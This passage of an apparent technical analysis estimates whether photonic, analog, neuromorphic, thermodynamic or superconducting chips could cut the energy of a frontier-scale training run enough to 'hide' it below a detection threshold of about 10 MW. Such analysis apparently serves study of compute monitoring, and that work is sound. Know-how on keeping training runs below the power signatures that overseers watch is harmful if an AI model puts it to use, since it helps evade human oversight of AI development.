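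Two other details favor the photonic processor in this comparison. Its 16-bit format gives a whole block of numbers one shared scale, and its analog arithmetic is less precise than a GPU's, so the H100's 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as efficient as its 16-bit arithmetic, may be a fairer comparison. The 78 W also seems to leave out the host server, in which two Intel processors manage up to eight photonic ones.

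Even at 0.61 pJ per FLOP, the processor alone would use 3.6 times the total energy allowed for hiding a run of Grok 4's size. It is an early machine, though, and Dumé reports that its designers think they could scale the arrays to 512 by 512. At that size, the conversion energy per operation would be a quarter of what it is now.

Other machines are much smaller or do different work. The Singapore company Lightelligence has built a processor with a 64 by 64 array that solves certain optimization problems 500 times faster than the best GPU systems. But its inputs are only ones and zeros, and its speed on these problems is weak evidence of how much energy training would need. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor with nine inputs and three outputs, built into a standard server rack.

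Microsoft's 2025 analog optical computer avoids many conversions between analog and digital by passing signals back and forth between light and analog electronics until they settle on an answer. This suits models that repeat the same calculation many times. The machine is a small laboratory prototype, and its advertised efficiency is a projection for much larger versions.

### What companies claim

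The German company Q.ANT announced its second-generation photonic processor in November 2025. The company claims 30 times lower energy use than GPUs and 50 times higher performance for complex AI workloads, according to *Computing at the Speed of Light* (2026), from the blog The Milo Way. A 30-fold saving would exceed the 25-fold break-even if it applied to a whole site during training. But if it applied only to the processor and the rest of the computing equipment stayed the same, the site's energy use would fall by a factor of about 2.2.

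The Milo Way says that light generates almost no heat during computation, but this leaves out the heat from the lasers, converters and memory. The American startup Neurophos advertises large gains over GPUs. Such claims can't support an estimate for training unless the company states the model, the precision and the power of the whole machine.

### What simulations find

Zhu, Ning and colleagues simulated three kinds of photonic processor with the same settings: 8-by-8 arrays, 12 colors of light, 8-bit precision and a 5 gigahertz clock. They counted the energy used by the lasers, modulators, converters and memory. Digital-to-analog converters and modulators used the most energy, consistently more than the laser or data movement. One design, a crossbar that can change both of its inputs quickly, was more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200.

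That result is encouraging but needs independent confirmation. Several of the review's authors helped develop the winning design, and some also helped write the simulator. The test was a single small calculation of about two million MACs. The wider problem, according to the review, is that published efficiencies for photonic processors differ by orders of magnitude, partly because some leave out the laser, the converters or the control circuits.

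Tomich and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversion and memory traffic use ten times as much energy as the photonic arithmetic. But in their own simulation, the photonic units used half the energy, 0.11 J of the 0.22 J needed to process 400 tokens with Llama-7B, a language model with 6.7 billion weights. Photonic units saved up to 50% of the energy compared with using GPUs alone.

The saving looks larger against a real GPU, because the simulation assumes that a GPU needs only 0.07 pJ per MAC. By its specifications, an H100 at peak speed would need about 1.9 J for the same work in 8-bit arithmetic, nearly nine times the simulated 0.22 J. But the H100's figure covers everything on a working chip, while the simulation leaves out noise, drift and calibration. The true saving could be anywhere between the simulated one and the one against the H100, or below both.

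When designers cut the power used by some parts of a photonic processor, the remaining parts account for a larger share of the total. Serunjogi and colleagues removed the multicolor light source and several other power-hungry parts, which cut power by 64% compared with an earlier photonic design of similar size. Memory then became the largest user of power in their chip.

The largest advertised gains tend to come from tasks that suit GPUs badly. In *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training*, Ranjan, Thakral and Sehgal (2026) simulated a chip that recognizes handwritten digits entirely with light, and calculated that it would be 220 to 330 times as energy-efficient as a GPU when handling one image at a time. The chip would use 10.83 W for 843 nanoseconds, or about 9 microjoules per image. The network needs only about 40,000 MACs, for which an H100 at peak efficiency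 would use about 0.06 microjoules. A GPU wastes most of its energy when it processes one small image, but far less in training, when it processes many examples together.

### Why the advantage could grow with model size

Anderson, Ma and colleagues make the best case for photonic computing in *Optical Transformers* (2023). They argue that light gains an advantage as models get wider and each layer handles longer vectors. Doubling the width doubles the inputs and outputs a layer must convert but quadruples its multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), so the conversion energy per MAC halves. The light needed per MAC also halves, because photon noise sets a minimum amount of light for each output, however many products are summed to produce it.

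Researchers first ran samples of a small language model's calculations on a prototype made of a display, a grid of adjustable pixels and detectors. They averaged repeated runs to remove random noise and measured the errors that remained. They then simulated complete models with similar errors and photon noise, and the models still worked well. The number of photons needed per MAC to match an 8-bit digital processor was almost inversely proportional to the model's width.

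From these results, Anderson and colleagues estimated that a photonic machine would be about 140 times as efficient as Nvidia's A100 for a model with 530 billion weights, and 8,500 times as efficient for a hypothetical model with four quadrillion. The estimate assumes the A100 uses 300 fJ per MAC, so a 100-fold gain would mean 1.5 fJ per FLOP, less than a hundredth of the 0.17 pJ limit. If the estimate is right, the matrix arithmetic of a frontier run would fall far below the satellite floor.

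The argument about width is sound, but it requires the array to grow with the model. For a 100-fold gain, Anderson and colleagues need arrays of 10,000 by 10,000 weights that complete a multiplication every 0.1 nanoseconds. Such an array has about 1,500 times as many weights as all four of Lightmatter's arrays together. Each of Lightmatter's arrays takes up 3.5 square centimeters, so at the same density the larger array would cover about two square meters, or 30 standard silicon wafers. Display-like devices can be much denser, but existing ones are far too slow. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that building a system that is fast, large and efficient at once is an open challenge.

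A photonic processor's energy advantage can shrink as models grow if its arrays stay small. *ENLighten* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the simulated energy advantage of a leading photonic design fell from about 30-fold on a very small image model to less than 10-fold on a medium-sized one. The larger model didn't fit on the chip, so the machine had to load weights and convert data repeatedly. Conversion and data movement often took more than half the energy.

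Holding the weights in place also uses power. Anderson and colleagues assume 5.6 microwatts per weight. For a model with a trillion weights, that is 5.6 MW, more than half of the 10 MW floor, before the machine calculates anything. Over a 100-day run of Grok 4's size, these weights would be idle more than 99% of the time, because the arrays would be much faster than the run requires. A developer could build fewer arrays and load the model piece by piece, but that would add back some of the energy used for conversion.

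Equipment outside the processor also uses energy. Lightmatter writes that data transfer would limit efficiency even if computing used almost no energy, and says it is now concentrating on optical links between chips. Such links could reduce the energy used for networking in ordinary GPU clusters too, so they wouldn't necessarily widen the gap between photonic and digital processors.

### What training adds

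All of these estimates are for running a finished model. Training does the same calculation (the forward pass) and then backpropagation (the backward pass), which needs two more matrix multiplications of about the same size for each layer. One calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, and the other how it depends on the weights.

If light did only the forward pass, it would handle one third of the matrix arithmetic, and the energy saving would be at most a factor of 1.5 even if the photonic part used no energy. Calculating the gradients for the inputs uses the same weights with rows and columns swapped, so an array that works in both directions could do that too, raising the maximum to 3. To save more, the machine must also calculate the gradients for the weights. Both matrices in that calculation are new each time, as in attention, so the machine has to convert both.

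Training also changes the weights after every batch of text, while Anderson and colleagues assume that the machine loads them once and reuses them forever. Rewriting the weights adds little energy if each copy of the model processes thousands of tokens between changes, as copies normally do in large training runs. At 20 pJ per weight, rewriting a trillion weights takes 20 J. A site at the 0.17 pJ limit could use about 10 million joules on a batch of 10 million tokens, and rewriting a thousand copies of the model would take 0.2% of that.

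If the backward pass needed 12 bits of precision instead of 8, the converters would use 16 times as much energy. Conversion in a 128 by 128 array would then take about 0.86 pJ per FLOP, five times the limit. Twelve bits may not be necessary, because Lightmatter's format rescales numbers in groups, much as digital chips do in 8-bit training. But Chen and colleagues report only 4-bit resolution for the silicon rings they fabricated, and nobody seems to have shown that a photonic machine can train a large language model at any precision.

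The training demonstrations so far are tiny. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* describes a processor trained to classify 112-by-112-pixel images. It performs 120 billion operations a second, about 1/8,000 of an H100's 16-bit peak.

Some researchers avoid the backward pass. Ranjan and colleagues trained their network digitally, then fine-tuned a simulation of the photonic chip by changing all its settings slightly at random and comparing the results. Each estimate of how to adjust the settings takes only two forward passes. But the estimates are noisy, and Ranjan and colleagues note that such methods converge slowly when there are many settings. Their network has 1,796 weights. For a network with a trillion weights, the extra forward passes would probably use far more energy than skipping the backward pass saved.

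### The gain for a whole site

The next table gives estimates of the efficiency multiplier for a site whose processors can do all of the training, including the backward pass. The estimates assume that GPUs use 57% of the IT power, as in Epoch AI's breakdown, and that cooling power falls in proportion. "Other equipment" means the rest of the servers and the network.

| Photonic processor compared with a GPU | Other equipment, per FLOP | Efficiency multiplier |
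|---|---|---|
| As efficient as Lightmatter's, compared with an H100 at 16 bits | Unchanged | 0.7–1.1 |
| 10 times as efficient | Unchanged | 2.1 |
| 100 times as efficient | Unchanged | 2.3 |
| 10 times as efficient | 10 times less energy | 10 |
| 100 times as efficient | 10 times less energy | 21 |
| 100 times as efficient | 100 times less energy | 100 |

A multiplier of about 1 to 3 seems realistic for processors that could fit into the current kind of server. A multiplier of 10 to 20 would require a new kind of machine in which each processor replaced many GPUs, so that the site needed far fewer servers and network links. No one has built such a machine, and even 20 is below the 25 needed to hide a run of Grok 4's size. To reach 100, the memory, host processors and network would have to improve as much as the arithmetic, and using light doesn't improve most of those.

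However, the factor of 25 starts from H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic. With Rubin GPUs and 8-bit arithmetic, the same run needs a further gain of only 2.4 to 3.6 times to reach 10 MW. A photonic processor 10 times as efficient as Rubin might provide most of that gain, even with little change to the rest of the site. For a run that already fills a one-gigawatt site with the newest chips, photonic processors would have to provide the full factor of 100.

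## Where the energy goes in analog, neuromorphic and thermodynamic processors

A photonic processor uses energy to turn numbers into light and back. An analog in-memory chip stores the weights in the same cells that do the multiplying, so it doesn't have to fetch them. That saves a lot of energy when a finished model answers one user at a time. It saves much less in training, because a GPU in training already uses each weight thousands of times after fetching it. Neuromorphic and thermodynamic chips save energy on tasks that have even less in common with training a language model.

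### Multiplying inside the memory

A memory cell's conductance, the current it lets through per volt, represents a weight. Suppose two cells in a column have conductances of 5 and 20 microsiemens, and the chip applies 0.2 V to the first and 0.1 V to the second. They let through 1 and 2 microamps. Both currents flow into the same wire, which carries 3 microamps, the weighted sum of the inputs. Other columns calculate other outputs from the same voltages at the same time. Most designs use pairs of cells for negative weights and subtract one current from the other.

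The multiplication itself needs little energy. A cell with a conductance of 5 microsiemens, held at 0.2 V for 100 nanoseconds, turns 20 femtojoules (fJ) into heat. Nvidia's A100 needs 1.4 picojoules (pJ), 70 times as much, to multiply two 16-bit numbers and add the result, according to the figures *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses to model GPUs. Its model predicts the measured energy of training runs with an average error of 3–4%.

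By the same figures, fetching a 16-bit weight from the A100's main memory takes 210 pJ. A GPU generating text for a single user fetches every weight again for each token, so it uses about 150 times as much energy to fetch weights as to do arithmetic. An in-memory chip avoids nearly all of that fetching energy.

In training, the GPU applies each weight to many tokens at once. If it uses a weight for 4,000 tokens per fetch, the 210 pJ works out to 0.05 pJ per multiplication, less than 4% of the energy for the arithmetic. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for one large 8-bit matrix multiplication on Nvidia's B200, where data movement took 17.9% of the energy and reading main memory took only 3.8%. Rewriting the software cut the share for data movement to 12.6%.

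Older measurements were very different. *Analyzing GPU Energy Consumption in Data Movement and Storage* (Delestrac, Miquel and colleagues, 2024) attributed up to 84% of an A100's dynamic energy (the part above its constant background use) to data movement. The tests included training ResNet-50, an image classifier whose smaller layers allow less data reuse. The B200 figure is probably a better guide to large language models, although it covers only a single multiplication, not a whole training run.

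### Reading out, digital steps and moving activations

A data converter reads out each column's current. At the 3.2 pJ per conversion assumed for photonic processors, the converter would use only about 6 fJ per multiplication in a column with 512 cells. A taller column spreads the conversion energy over more cells but may need a more precise converter.

Digital circuits usually handle the steps between layers, such as normalization, which rescales a layer's numbers. On a GPU, these steps run on general-purpose arithmetic units, which use 13 pJ per operation, compared with 0.7 pJ for the matrix units, according to Karfakis and colleagues' figures. If a model needed one general-purpose operation for every 1,000 matrix operations, the general-purpose operations would add less than 2% to the A100's arithmetic energy. But if analog arrays cut the energy of each matrix operation by a factor of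 100, the general-purpose operations would use almost twice as much energy as the matrix operations.

The activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, still have to move too. Karfakis and colleagues assume 64 pJ per byte for links between GPUs. If a one-byte activation crossed such a link to reach an array with 512 columns, it would be used in 512 multiplications and 512 additions, so the link would use 0.06 pJ per FLOP. That is about a third of the 0.17 pJ limit for hiding a run of Grok 4's size. Placing many arrays on one chip would reduce this energy per FLOP, because the arrays could share each activation that arrives.

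IBM's best-known analog chip has 35 million cells and uses about three per weight, so one copy of a trillion-weight model would fill about 90,000 chips. Denser cells would reduce that number. Many kinds of cell keep their conductance without power, an advantage over photonic designs that need electricity to hold each weight in place.

### What measured chips achieve

IBM has made several of the most complete analog chips. Their phase-change cells contain a material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when disordered, and pulses of heat change the mix. In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (2023), Ambrogio and colleagues report up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule. They spread a speech-recognition model with 45 million weights over five of these chips and nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary software.

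The figure of 12.4 trillion operations per joule covers IBM's chip but not the digital steps that ran outside it. The B200 in Liu and colleagues' test achieved 2.9 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, counting everything on the board, including main memory. IBM's chip was therefore roughly four times as efficient, though its figure covers fewer components. Nvidia's Rubin reaches 8 to 10 trillion at its specified 8-bit peak, so the advantage over the best digital chips may have mostly disappeared.

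A second IBM chip has 64 cores and includes some of the digital processing. In *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory for deep neural network inference* (2023), Le Gallo and colleagues report 9.76 trillion operations per joule for matrix multiplications with 8-bit inputs and outputs. At its top speed, the chip uses about 6.5 W. Its arrays hold only 4.2 million weights, and the main test was classifying small images.

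More recent work has focused on whether language models can tolerate analog noise. Büchel and colleagues, in *Analog Foundation Models* (2025), retrained models with up to 3.8 billion weights while simulating the noise of analog hardware. The retrained models did about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. This result is encouraging for running trained models, but it isn't a measurement of energy.

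*Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used real hardware, a cluster of 16 analog chips with flash memory. Ordinary language models write one token at a time and can't revise it, so a mistake caused by noise affects everything that follows. Diffusion language models start with masked text and refine it over several rounds. Feng and colleagues found that these models tolerate 1.4 to 3 times as much noise in the weights as ordinary ones. The extra rounds take computation, so greater tolerance for noise doesn't necessarily mean less energy per answer.

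Attention is harder for in-memory chips because its matrices change with every text. *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (2024) proposes gain cells, which store a number as charge on a capacitor and are easy to rewrite. One array compares the current token with earlier ones and sends the results as pulses to a second array, which calculates the output. The signal stays analog between the two arrays, and a digital counter measures the final pulses.

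Even if this design used very little energy for attention, the other layers would use as much as before. The charge in the silicon gain cells also leaks away with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, after which only 37% is left. The backward pass of training may need the stored values much later, so the machine would have to store them elsewhere or write them again.

### Training in the array

Writing a weight takes far more energy than reading it. Setting a phase-change cell takes roughly 10 pJ or more, about 500 times the 20 fJ needed for a multiplication. How much this adds to the machine's energy use depends on how often it writes weights.

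Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, so the limit of 0.17 pJ per FLOP allows about 1 pJ per weight per token. A machine that rewrote every cell after every token would exceed this limit tenfold. Writing only once per batch would take a negligible share of the energy, as with photonic arrays. But then other hardware, usually digital, has to calculate the changes and store them until the end of the batch.

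In-memory training tries to avoid this by calculating the changes in the array itself. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) describes a method that works as follows:

1. The chip applies a layer's inputs to the array as voltages and reads the outputs.
2. After the last layer, digital circuits calculate the error in the model's answer. The chip sends the error back through the same arrays in the opposite direction, which gives each earlier layer its own share.
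3. The chip sends random pulses along the rows and columns. The size of the input sets how often pulses arrive from one side, and the size of the error sets how often they arrive from the other. A cell changes only when two pulses coincide. With pulses in 30% and 20% of 100 time slots, about six coincide, so the average change is proportional to the input times the error. That product is the gradient, the adjustment that training requires.
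4. These changes collect in one array. The chip regularly transfers them to other arrays, and the layer's weights are a weighted sum of all of them. Several cells with few distinct levels can therefore represent one precise number.

At 10 pJ per change, cells could change at most once every ten tokens on average without exceeding the limit. Smaller pulses would allow more frequent changes if they still changed the cells reliably.

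Real cells also respond unevenly. A pulse meant to raise a cell's conductance may change it more than a pulse meant to lower it, so equal numbers of both don't cancel. *Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements* (2025) shows that this pulls the weights toward wrong values. A method called Tiki-Taka corrects the error with an additional array that settles at zero. The paper proves that the method converges under its assumptions and tests it in simulations.

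Analog memory cells also drift and wear out. The conductance of a phase-change cell typically falls roughly as t^−0.05, where t is the time since the last write, so an untouched cell loses about a fifth of its conductance between its first day and its hundredth. Wear depends on the number of writes. A run of Grok 4's size on a trillion-weight model would have about 8 million batches of 10 million tokens. Flash cells usually survive no more than about 100,000 writes, so they would fail early in the run even with one write per batch. Phase-change cells last much longer, but updating them once every ten tokens would mean trillions of small changes to each cell.

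The best-known training experiment with real analog devices was small and ran partly in software. In *Equivalent-accuracy accelerated neural-network training using analogue memory* (2018), Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM trained networks with up to 204,900 weights to classify images, and matched the accuracy of ordinary software. They collected small weight changes on capacitors, which respond more evenly than phase-change cells, and moved them to the phase-change cells from time to time.

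They calculated that a full chip would achieve 28 trillion operations per joule, about 100 times as many as the GPUs of the time but only about three to four times Rubin's 8-bit peak. A model with a trillion weights would be about five million times as large as the network they trained.

Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, use a much larger model, Llama-3-8B, but keep its eight billion weights fixed and train only a small set of added weights. These adapt the model to a new task and to the hardware's errors. The method adds up small updates until the total is large enough to write. It improved results under noisy conditions, but it only adapts a finished model, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train one.

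### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic chips save energy by skipping unnecessary calculations. If only a tenth of a network's neurons are active and only a tenth of its connections exist, the chip needs to do only 1% of the multiplications. These chips also store the neurons' data in small memories next to the circuits that use it, so the remaining calculations require little data movement.

Intel's Hala Point, announced in April 2024, is one of the largest neuromorphic machines. It contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips with 1.15 billion artificial neurons and uses at most 2.6 kW. Intel reports a speed of up to 20 quadrillion operations a second, which matches the 8-bit peak of about ten H100s, and an efficiency of more than 15 trillion operations per joule. That efficiency is five times the B200's result in Liu and colleagues' test, and one and a half to two times Rubin's specified peak.

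These figures come from an artificial task in which Intel fed random noise to a network with nine tenths of its connections removed and about a tenth of its neurons active. They can't be applied to the usual training of language models, in which most connections and neurons take part. Loihi 2 can adjust connections using information available at each neuron, but nobody seems to have used such learning rules to train a large language model.

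The best evidence on language models comes from a smaller test. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million weights to the chip. Their preliminary estimate is that it would use half the energy of ordinary language models on a small GPU made for portable devices. The model was already trained when they moved it to Loihi 2.

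### Thermodynamic chips

A thermodynamic chip uses its own noise to draw random samples, which a digital computer has to generate with many steps of arithmetic. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) compares the process to a gas settling into equilibrium, where the probability of a state falls exponentially as its energy rises. The couplings between the circuits determine which states are likely.

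*Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) describes a machine that the American company Normal Computing built from eight coupled electrical circuits on a circuit board. It can draw random samples or invert a small matrix. To invert a matrix, the researchers set the couplings to match it and let noise make the voltages fluctuate. The way the voltages vary together then gives the inverse. The experiment shows that the principle works, but eight circuits are too few to test whether it saves energy on a useful problem. In August 2025 the company announced that it had finished designing its first chip, CN101, and was aiming for up to 1,000 times better energy efficiency on some tasks.

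Extropic, another American startup, uses probabilistic bits, or p-bits. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) describes these as circuits that switch randomly between 0 and 1, with odds that depend on the p-bits around them. In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, Extropic's researchers estimate that their design could match GPUs on a simple task, generating 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing, with about 10,000 times less energy. The energy figure comes from a model of a future system, not measurements of a complete one.

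*Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) calculates an even larger energy saving, about ten million times, for generating images. It concludes that "the remaining work is engineering," but a great deal of that work remains because the saving is theoretical.

Sampling is also a small part of the computation in most large models. An image diffusion model alternates between running a neural network and drawing random numbers, and the network usually needs far more computation. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* proposes using a probabilistic computer only for the random step. Training a language model needs even less sampling, because the matrix multiplications of the forward and backward passes make up almost all of the work. A thermodynamic chip could help hide a frontier run only if developers found a way to train comparable models mostly by sampling.

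### Making the arithmetic 100 times cheaper

The saving for a whole site depends on how much of its energy goes into matrix arithmetic today. *Kareus* (Wu, Chung and Chowdhury, 2026) measured the training of Qwen 3 1.7B, a small language model, on 16 A100s. Each step took 5.6 seconds and used 26,745 J, of which 5,372 J was static energy, which the chips use whether or not they are working. That is 299 W per GPU, including 60 W of static power.

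Each GPU performed 99 trillion FLOP a second. At 0.7 pJ per FLOP, the arithmetic used 69 W, or 23% of the GPU's power. The GPUs may also have repeated some of the forward pass to save memory. If the 99 trillion figure leaves out that work, the share could be about 30%. The rest went to static power, data movement and other operations.

Arithmetic's share of the energy should be higher for a large model that keeps its GPUs busier. In the B200's matrix multiplication, 82% of the energy went into things other than data movement. That is a generous upper limit for arithmetic, because it includes the chip's background power. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), an idle H100 used 72.5 W, about a tenth of the 696 W it reached in a stress test. If the B200 is similar, arithmetic took no more than about 72% of the energy.

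These are shares of the GPU's energy. Epoch AI's breakdown gives GPUs 57% of a site's IT power, while Ardestani and colleagues report that they typically take more than 70% of the power of a rack. The next table uses 57% for the small training run and 70% for the ceiling. It also includes a round assumption of 60% for the share of arithmetic in IT energy. With that assumption, making the arithmetic 100 times cheaper gives:

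efficiency multiplier = 1 ÷ (0.40 + 0.60 ÷ 100) = 2.46

| Basis | Arithmetic's share of IT energy | Efficiency multiplier | Power for the 250 MW run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' small training run | 13% | 1.15 | 217 MW |
| Ceiling from one B200 matrix multiplication | 50% | 2.0 | 125 MW |
| Round assumption | 60% | 2.5 | 102 MW |

The multipliers assume that cooling and power losses fall in proportion to IT power, and that analog hardware could do all the matrix arithmetic of training, including the backward pass, at the required precision. The round assumption is ten percentage points above the ceiling, so 2.5 is an optimistic estimate for a machine in which only the arithmetic improves, and it would hardly rise even if the arithmetic used no energy.

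An in-memory chip would also avoid some data movement. If GPUs used 70% of the IT power and everything inside them needed only a hundredth of the energy, the multiplier would be 3.3 and the run would still need 77 MW. Under the earlier 60% assumption, cutting the energy for arithmetic by a factor of 100 and for everything else by a factor of 10 would give a multiplier of 22, slightly short of the 25 needed to reach 10 MW.

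Ordinary changes to the rest of the machine can save more energy than a new way of doing arithmetic. Karfakis and colleagues simulated the training of a 70-billion-weight model on 64 A100s and found that doubling the memory would cut energy by 28%, provided the developer also changed how the GPUs shared the work. That reduces energy by a factor of 1.4, which is more than the small training run would gain from arithmetic that used a hundredth of the energy.

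For a run of Grok 4's size on Rubin GPUs in 8-bit arithmetic, a multiplier of 2.5 would cut the power from 24–36 MW to 10–15 MW, close to the satellite floor. A run that fills a one-gigawatt site would still draw about 400 MW.

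## Superconducting computers and the cooling plants they need

Photonic and analog processors save energy mainly on arithmetic and leave much of the machine unchanged. Superconducting circuits could also save energy on moving data, because their wires have no electrical resistance. But the refrigerator that keeps them a few degrees above absolute zero uses far more electricity than the circuits do, and it is unusual industrial equipment. A superconducting computer could therefore use much less power than a GPU cluster and still be recognizable by its refrigerator to someone who knew what to look for.

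### Computing with magnetic pulses

A current in a superconducting ring flows indefinitely. The magnetic flux through the ring can only be a whole multiple of the flux quantum (2.07 × 10^-15 weber), so a ring can store a bit as the presence or absence of one quantum. Engineers interrupt the ring with a Josephson junction, a thin barrier between two superconductors, to let a quantum in or out. Current crosses the junction without resistance up to a critical value. Above that value the junction switches, one flux quantum passes through it, and a voltage pulse about a trillionth of a second long travels down the wire.

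Gates work by adding currents. In a simplified AND gate, the output junction might switch at 10 microamps, with a steady supply of 6 microamps and another 3 from each input pulse. One pulse brings the total to 9, which is too low to switch the junction, but two bring it to 12, so the junction switches and sends out its own pulse.

Each switch releases energy roughly equal to the critical current times the flux quantum, which is 2 × 10^-20 J at 10 microamps. *The need for sustainable hardware*, from the Belgian chip research institute imec, gives the same figure. Charging the wire that goes with one transistor in an H100 takes about 1,200 times as much energy.

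Niobium, the usual material, superconducts only below about 9 K, and circuits must stay well below that temperature to carry useful currents. Liquid helium, which boils at 4.2 K, is the obvious coolant. imec's newer compound, niobium-titanium nitride, superconducts up to 14 K, but thermal noise affects warmer circuits more. At room temperature, an energy of 2 × 10^-20 J is only about seven times Landauer's bound, far too little to prevent constant errors.

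Circuit families differ mostly in how they supply the current. Older designs feed the junctions through resistors, which waste energy even when nothing switches. Newer designs avoid the resistors, but distributing the current can still take more power than switching the junctions, according to *Integration and Resource Estimation of Cryoelectronics for Superconducting Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computers* (2026). imec uses alternating current instead. Adiabatic circuits apply the idea behind reversible computing, changing the current slowly to recover most of the energy.

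### What it takes to stay at 4 K

A refrigerator takes heat Q from the cold circuits at temperature T_cold, uses work W, and releases Q + W at the outside temperature T_warm. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so:

(Q + W) ÷ T_warm ≥ Q ÷ T_cold, and therefore W ≥ Q × (T_warm ÷ T_cold − 1)

A refrigerator that removes heat at 4 K and releases it at 300 K needs at least 74 watts of power for each watt of heat it removes. The minimum falls to 70.4 watts at 4.2 K, as Gistau calculates in a lecture on helium refrigeration, and to 65.7 watts at 4.5 K.

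Real plants need several times more power than the ideal. The refrigerators at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, use 230 W of power for each watt of heat they remove at 4.5 K (Claudet, *LHC Cryogenics design and operation*). That is about 29% of the ideal efficiency, and these refrigerators are among the best ever built. Claudet also notes that a plant's efficiency relative to the ideal depends on its size rather than its temperature. Small coolers can be very inefficient. *Cryogenic Refrigeration Efficiency Over a Large Range of Temperature* (Haberstroh, 2024) gives a range from 35% of the ideal down to less than 1%.

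If cooling takes 300 W of electricity per watt of heat removed, a 10 MW site could remove about 33 kW of heat from its cold circuits. At CERN's figure of 230 W, it could remove about 43 kW. Both estimates assume that the site uses no power for storage, ordinary servers or lights.

Cooling uses up most of the junction's advantage over the transistor. If the cooling plant draws 300 W for each watt of heat it removes, a switch that releases 2 × 10^-20 J requires 6 × 10^-18 J of electricity, and the 1,200-fold advantage shrinks to about fourfold. A larger gain must come from the lossless wires or from doing each calculation with fewer switches.

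A training run of Grok 4's size on 10 MW for 100 days can use 0.17 pJ per FLOP in total. The cold circuits can use only 0.58 fJ of that, enough for about 29,000 junction switches. *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* (Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) describes an imec circuit with about 8,000 junctions that multiplies two 16-bit numbers and adds the result, which counts as two FLOPs. If every junction switched once, the arithmetic would use only 14% of the energy available to the cold circuits.

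### What the designers claim

An imec design in slides published by the industry association SEMI (2021) fits into three racks, performs 10^18 FLOP/s, and releases 1 kW of heat at cryogenic temperature. With a commercial cooler, it would draw 320 kW of electricity, or 0.32 pJ per FLOP. That is nearly twice the limit for hiding a training run of Grok 4's size.

By 2024 imec was describing a stack of 100 boards, about the size of a shoebox, that would perform 20 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. It would still release 1 kW of heat in the cold and need 500 kW of power in total, or 0.025 pJ per FLOP. The projected efficiency had improved nearly 13-fold in three years, but nobody had built either machine.

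If the 2024 figures are right, one stack would match the peak speed of 20,000 H100s, which need about 31 MW, and would be around 60 times as efficient. At 35% utilization, eight stacks could do a run of Grok 4's size in 100 days on about 4 MW. The advantage over newer digital chips would be smaller, roughly 20-fold against Rubin's 16-bit peak and 8- to 10-fold in 8-bit arithmetic.

But the 1 kW looks optimistic. At 20 exaFLOP/s, it allows 5,000 junction switches for each multiplication and addition. The circuit in Kundu and colleagues' paper has 8,000 junctions, so that is enough only if many of them don't switch, and memory, clocks and control circuits need some of the power too. The run would draw more than 10 MW if the stacks used 2.4 times as much power as imec expects.

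Kundu and colleagues also simulated training and found that 64 superconducting processors would train three GPT models 3.5 to 4.4 times as fast as 64 H100s. They left the power breakdown for future work, so the result covers speed but not energy. It also assumes that each processor can exchange 16 terabytes a second with main memory, while the baseline design in the same paper provides 0.47.

Snowcap Compute, an American startup, expects its chips to deliver about 25 times the performance per watt of the best chips of 2025, including cooling, according to The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025). That equals the break-even multiplier for a run of Grok 4's size on H100s, but if Snowcap's processors replaced only the GPUs, the site's multiplier would be about 2.2. Snowcap's founding team includes Anna Herr and Quentin Herr, who also co-wrote the imec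 simulation, so its claim isn't independent support for imec's. Its chief executive, Michael Lafferty, doesn't expect customers to use the gain to save electricity: "Power (efficiency) is nice, but performance sells."

Claims about the energy efficiency of adiabatic logic vary far more. Christopher Ayala of Yokohama National University, who helped build an adiabatic processor called MANA, says it is about 80 times as efficient as 7-nanometer transistors when cooling is included, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Superconducting Microprocessors?*. *A Life-Cycle Energy and Inventory Analysis of Adiabatic Quantum-Flux-Parametron Circuits* (2023) calculates a 10,000-fold advantage in use, which falls to about 200-fold when manufacturing is included. *Beyond Moore's technologies* (2017) cites a ten-million-fold advantage on one small algorithm, but the comparison is with a reconfigurable chip, which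 uses much more energy than a chip designed for a single task.

At the other extreme, *Superconductor Digital Electronics* (2016) estimates that a hypothetical non-adiabatic processor would use roughly 3 to 30 times as much power as an ordinary 100 W chip of the same complexity, depending on the cooler. Published estimates therefore range from 30 times worse to ten million times better. They describe different circuits, and newer designs waste less than the one in the 2016 paper, but the range is this wide mostly because so little has been measured on a complete machine.

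### What exists so far

Researchers have built a chip called MANA with a little over 20,000 junctions, which would be enough for two of imec's multipliers. They ran its data-processing part at 2.5 gigahertz, but on a separate chip.

In September 2026 imec reported a circuit with 3.8 million junctions per square centimeter and three layers of wiring, a record according to Electronics For You's *Superconducting Circuits Reach Record Density*. The designs for AI assume 400 million junctions per square centimeter and 16 layers of wiring. At imec's density, a chip the size of the one Kundu and colleagues simulated would hold about 680 multipliers instead of 400,000. Even at 400 million junctions per square centimeter, 400,000 multipliers would not fit on a single layer, so the design may depend on stacking.

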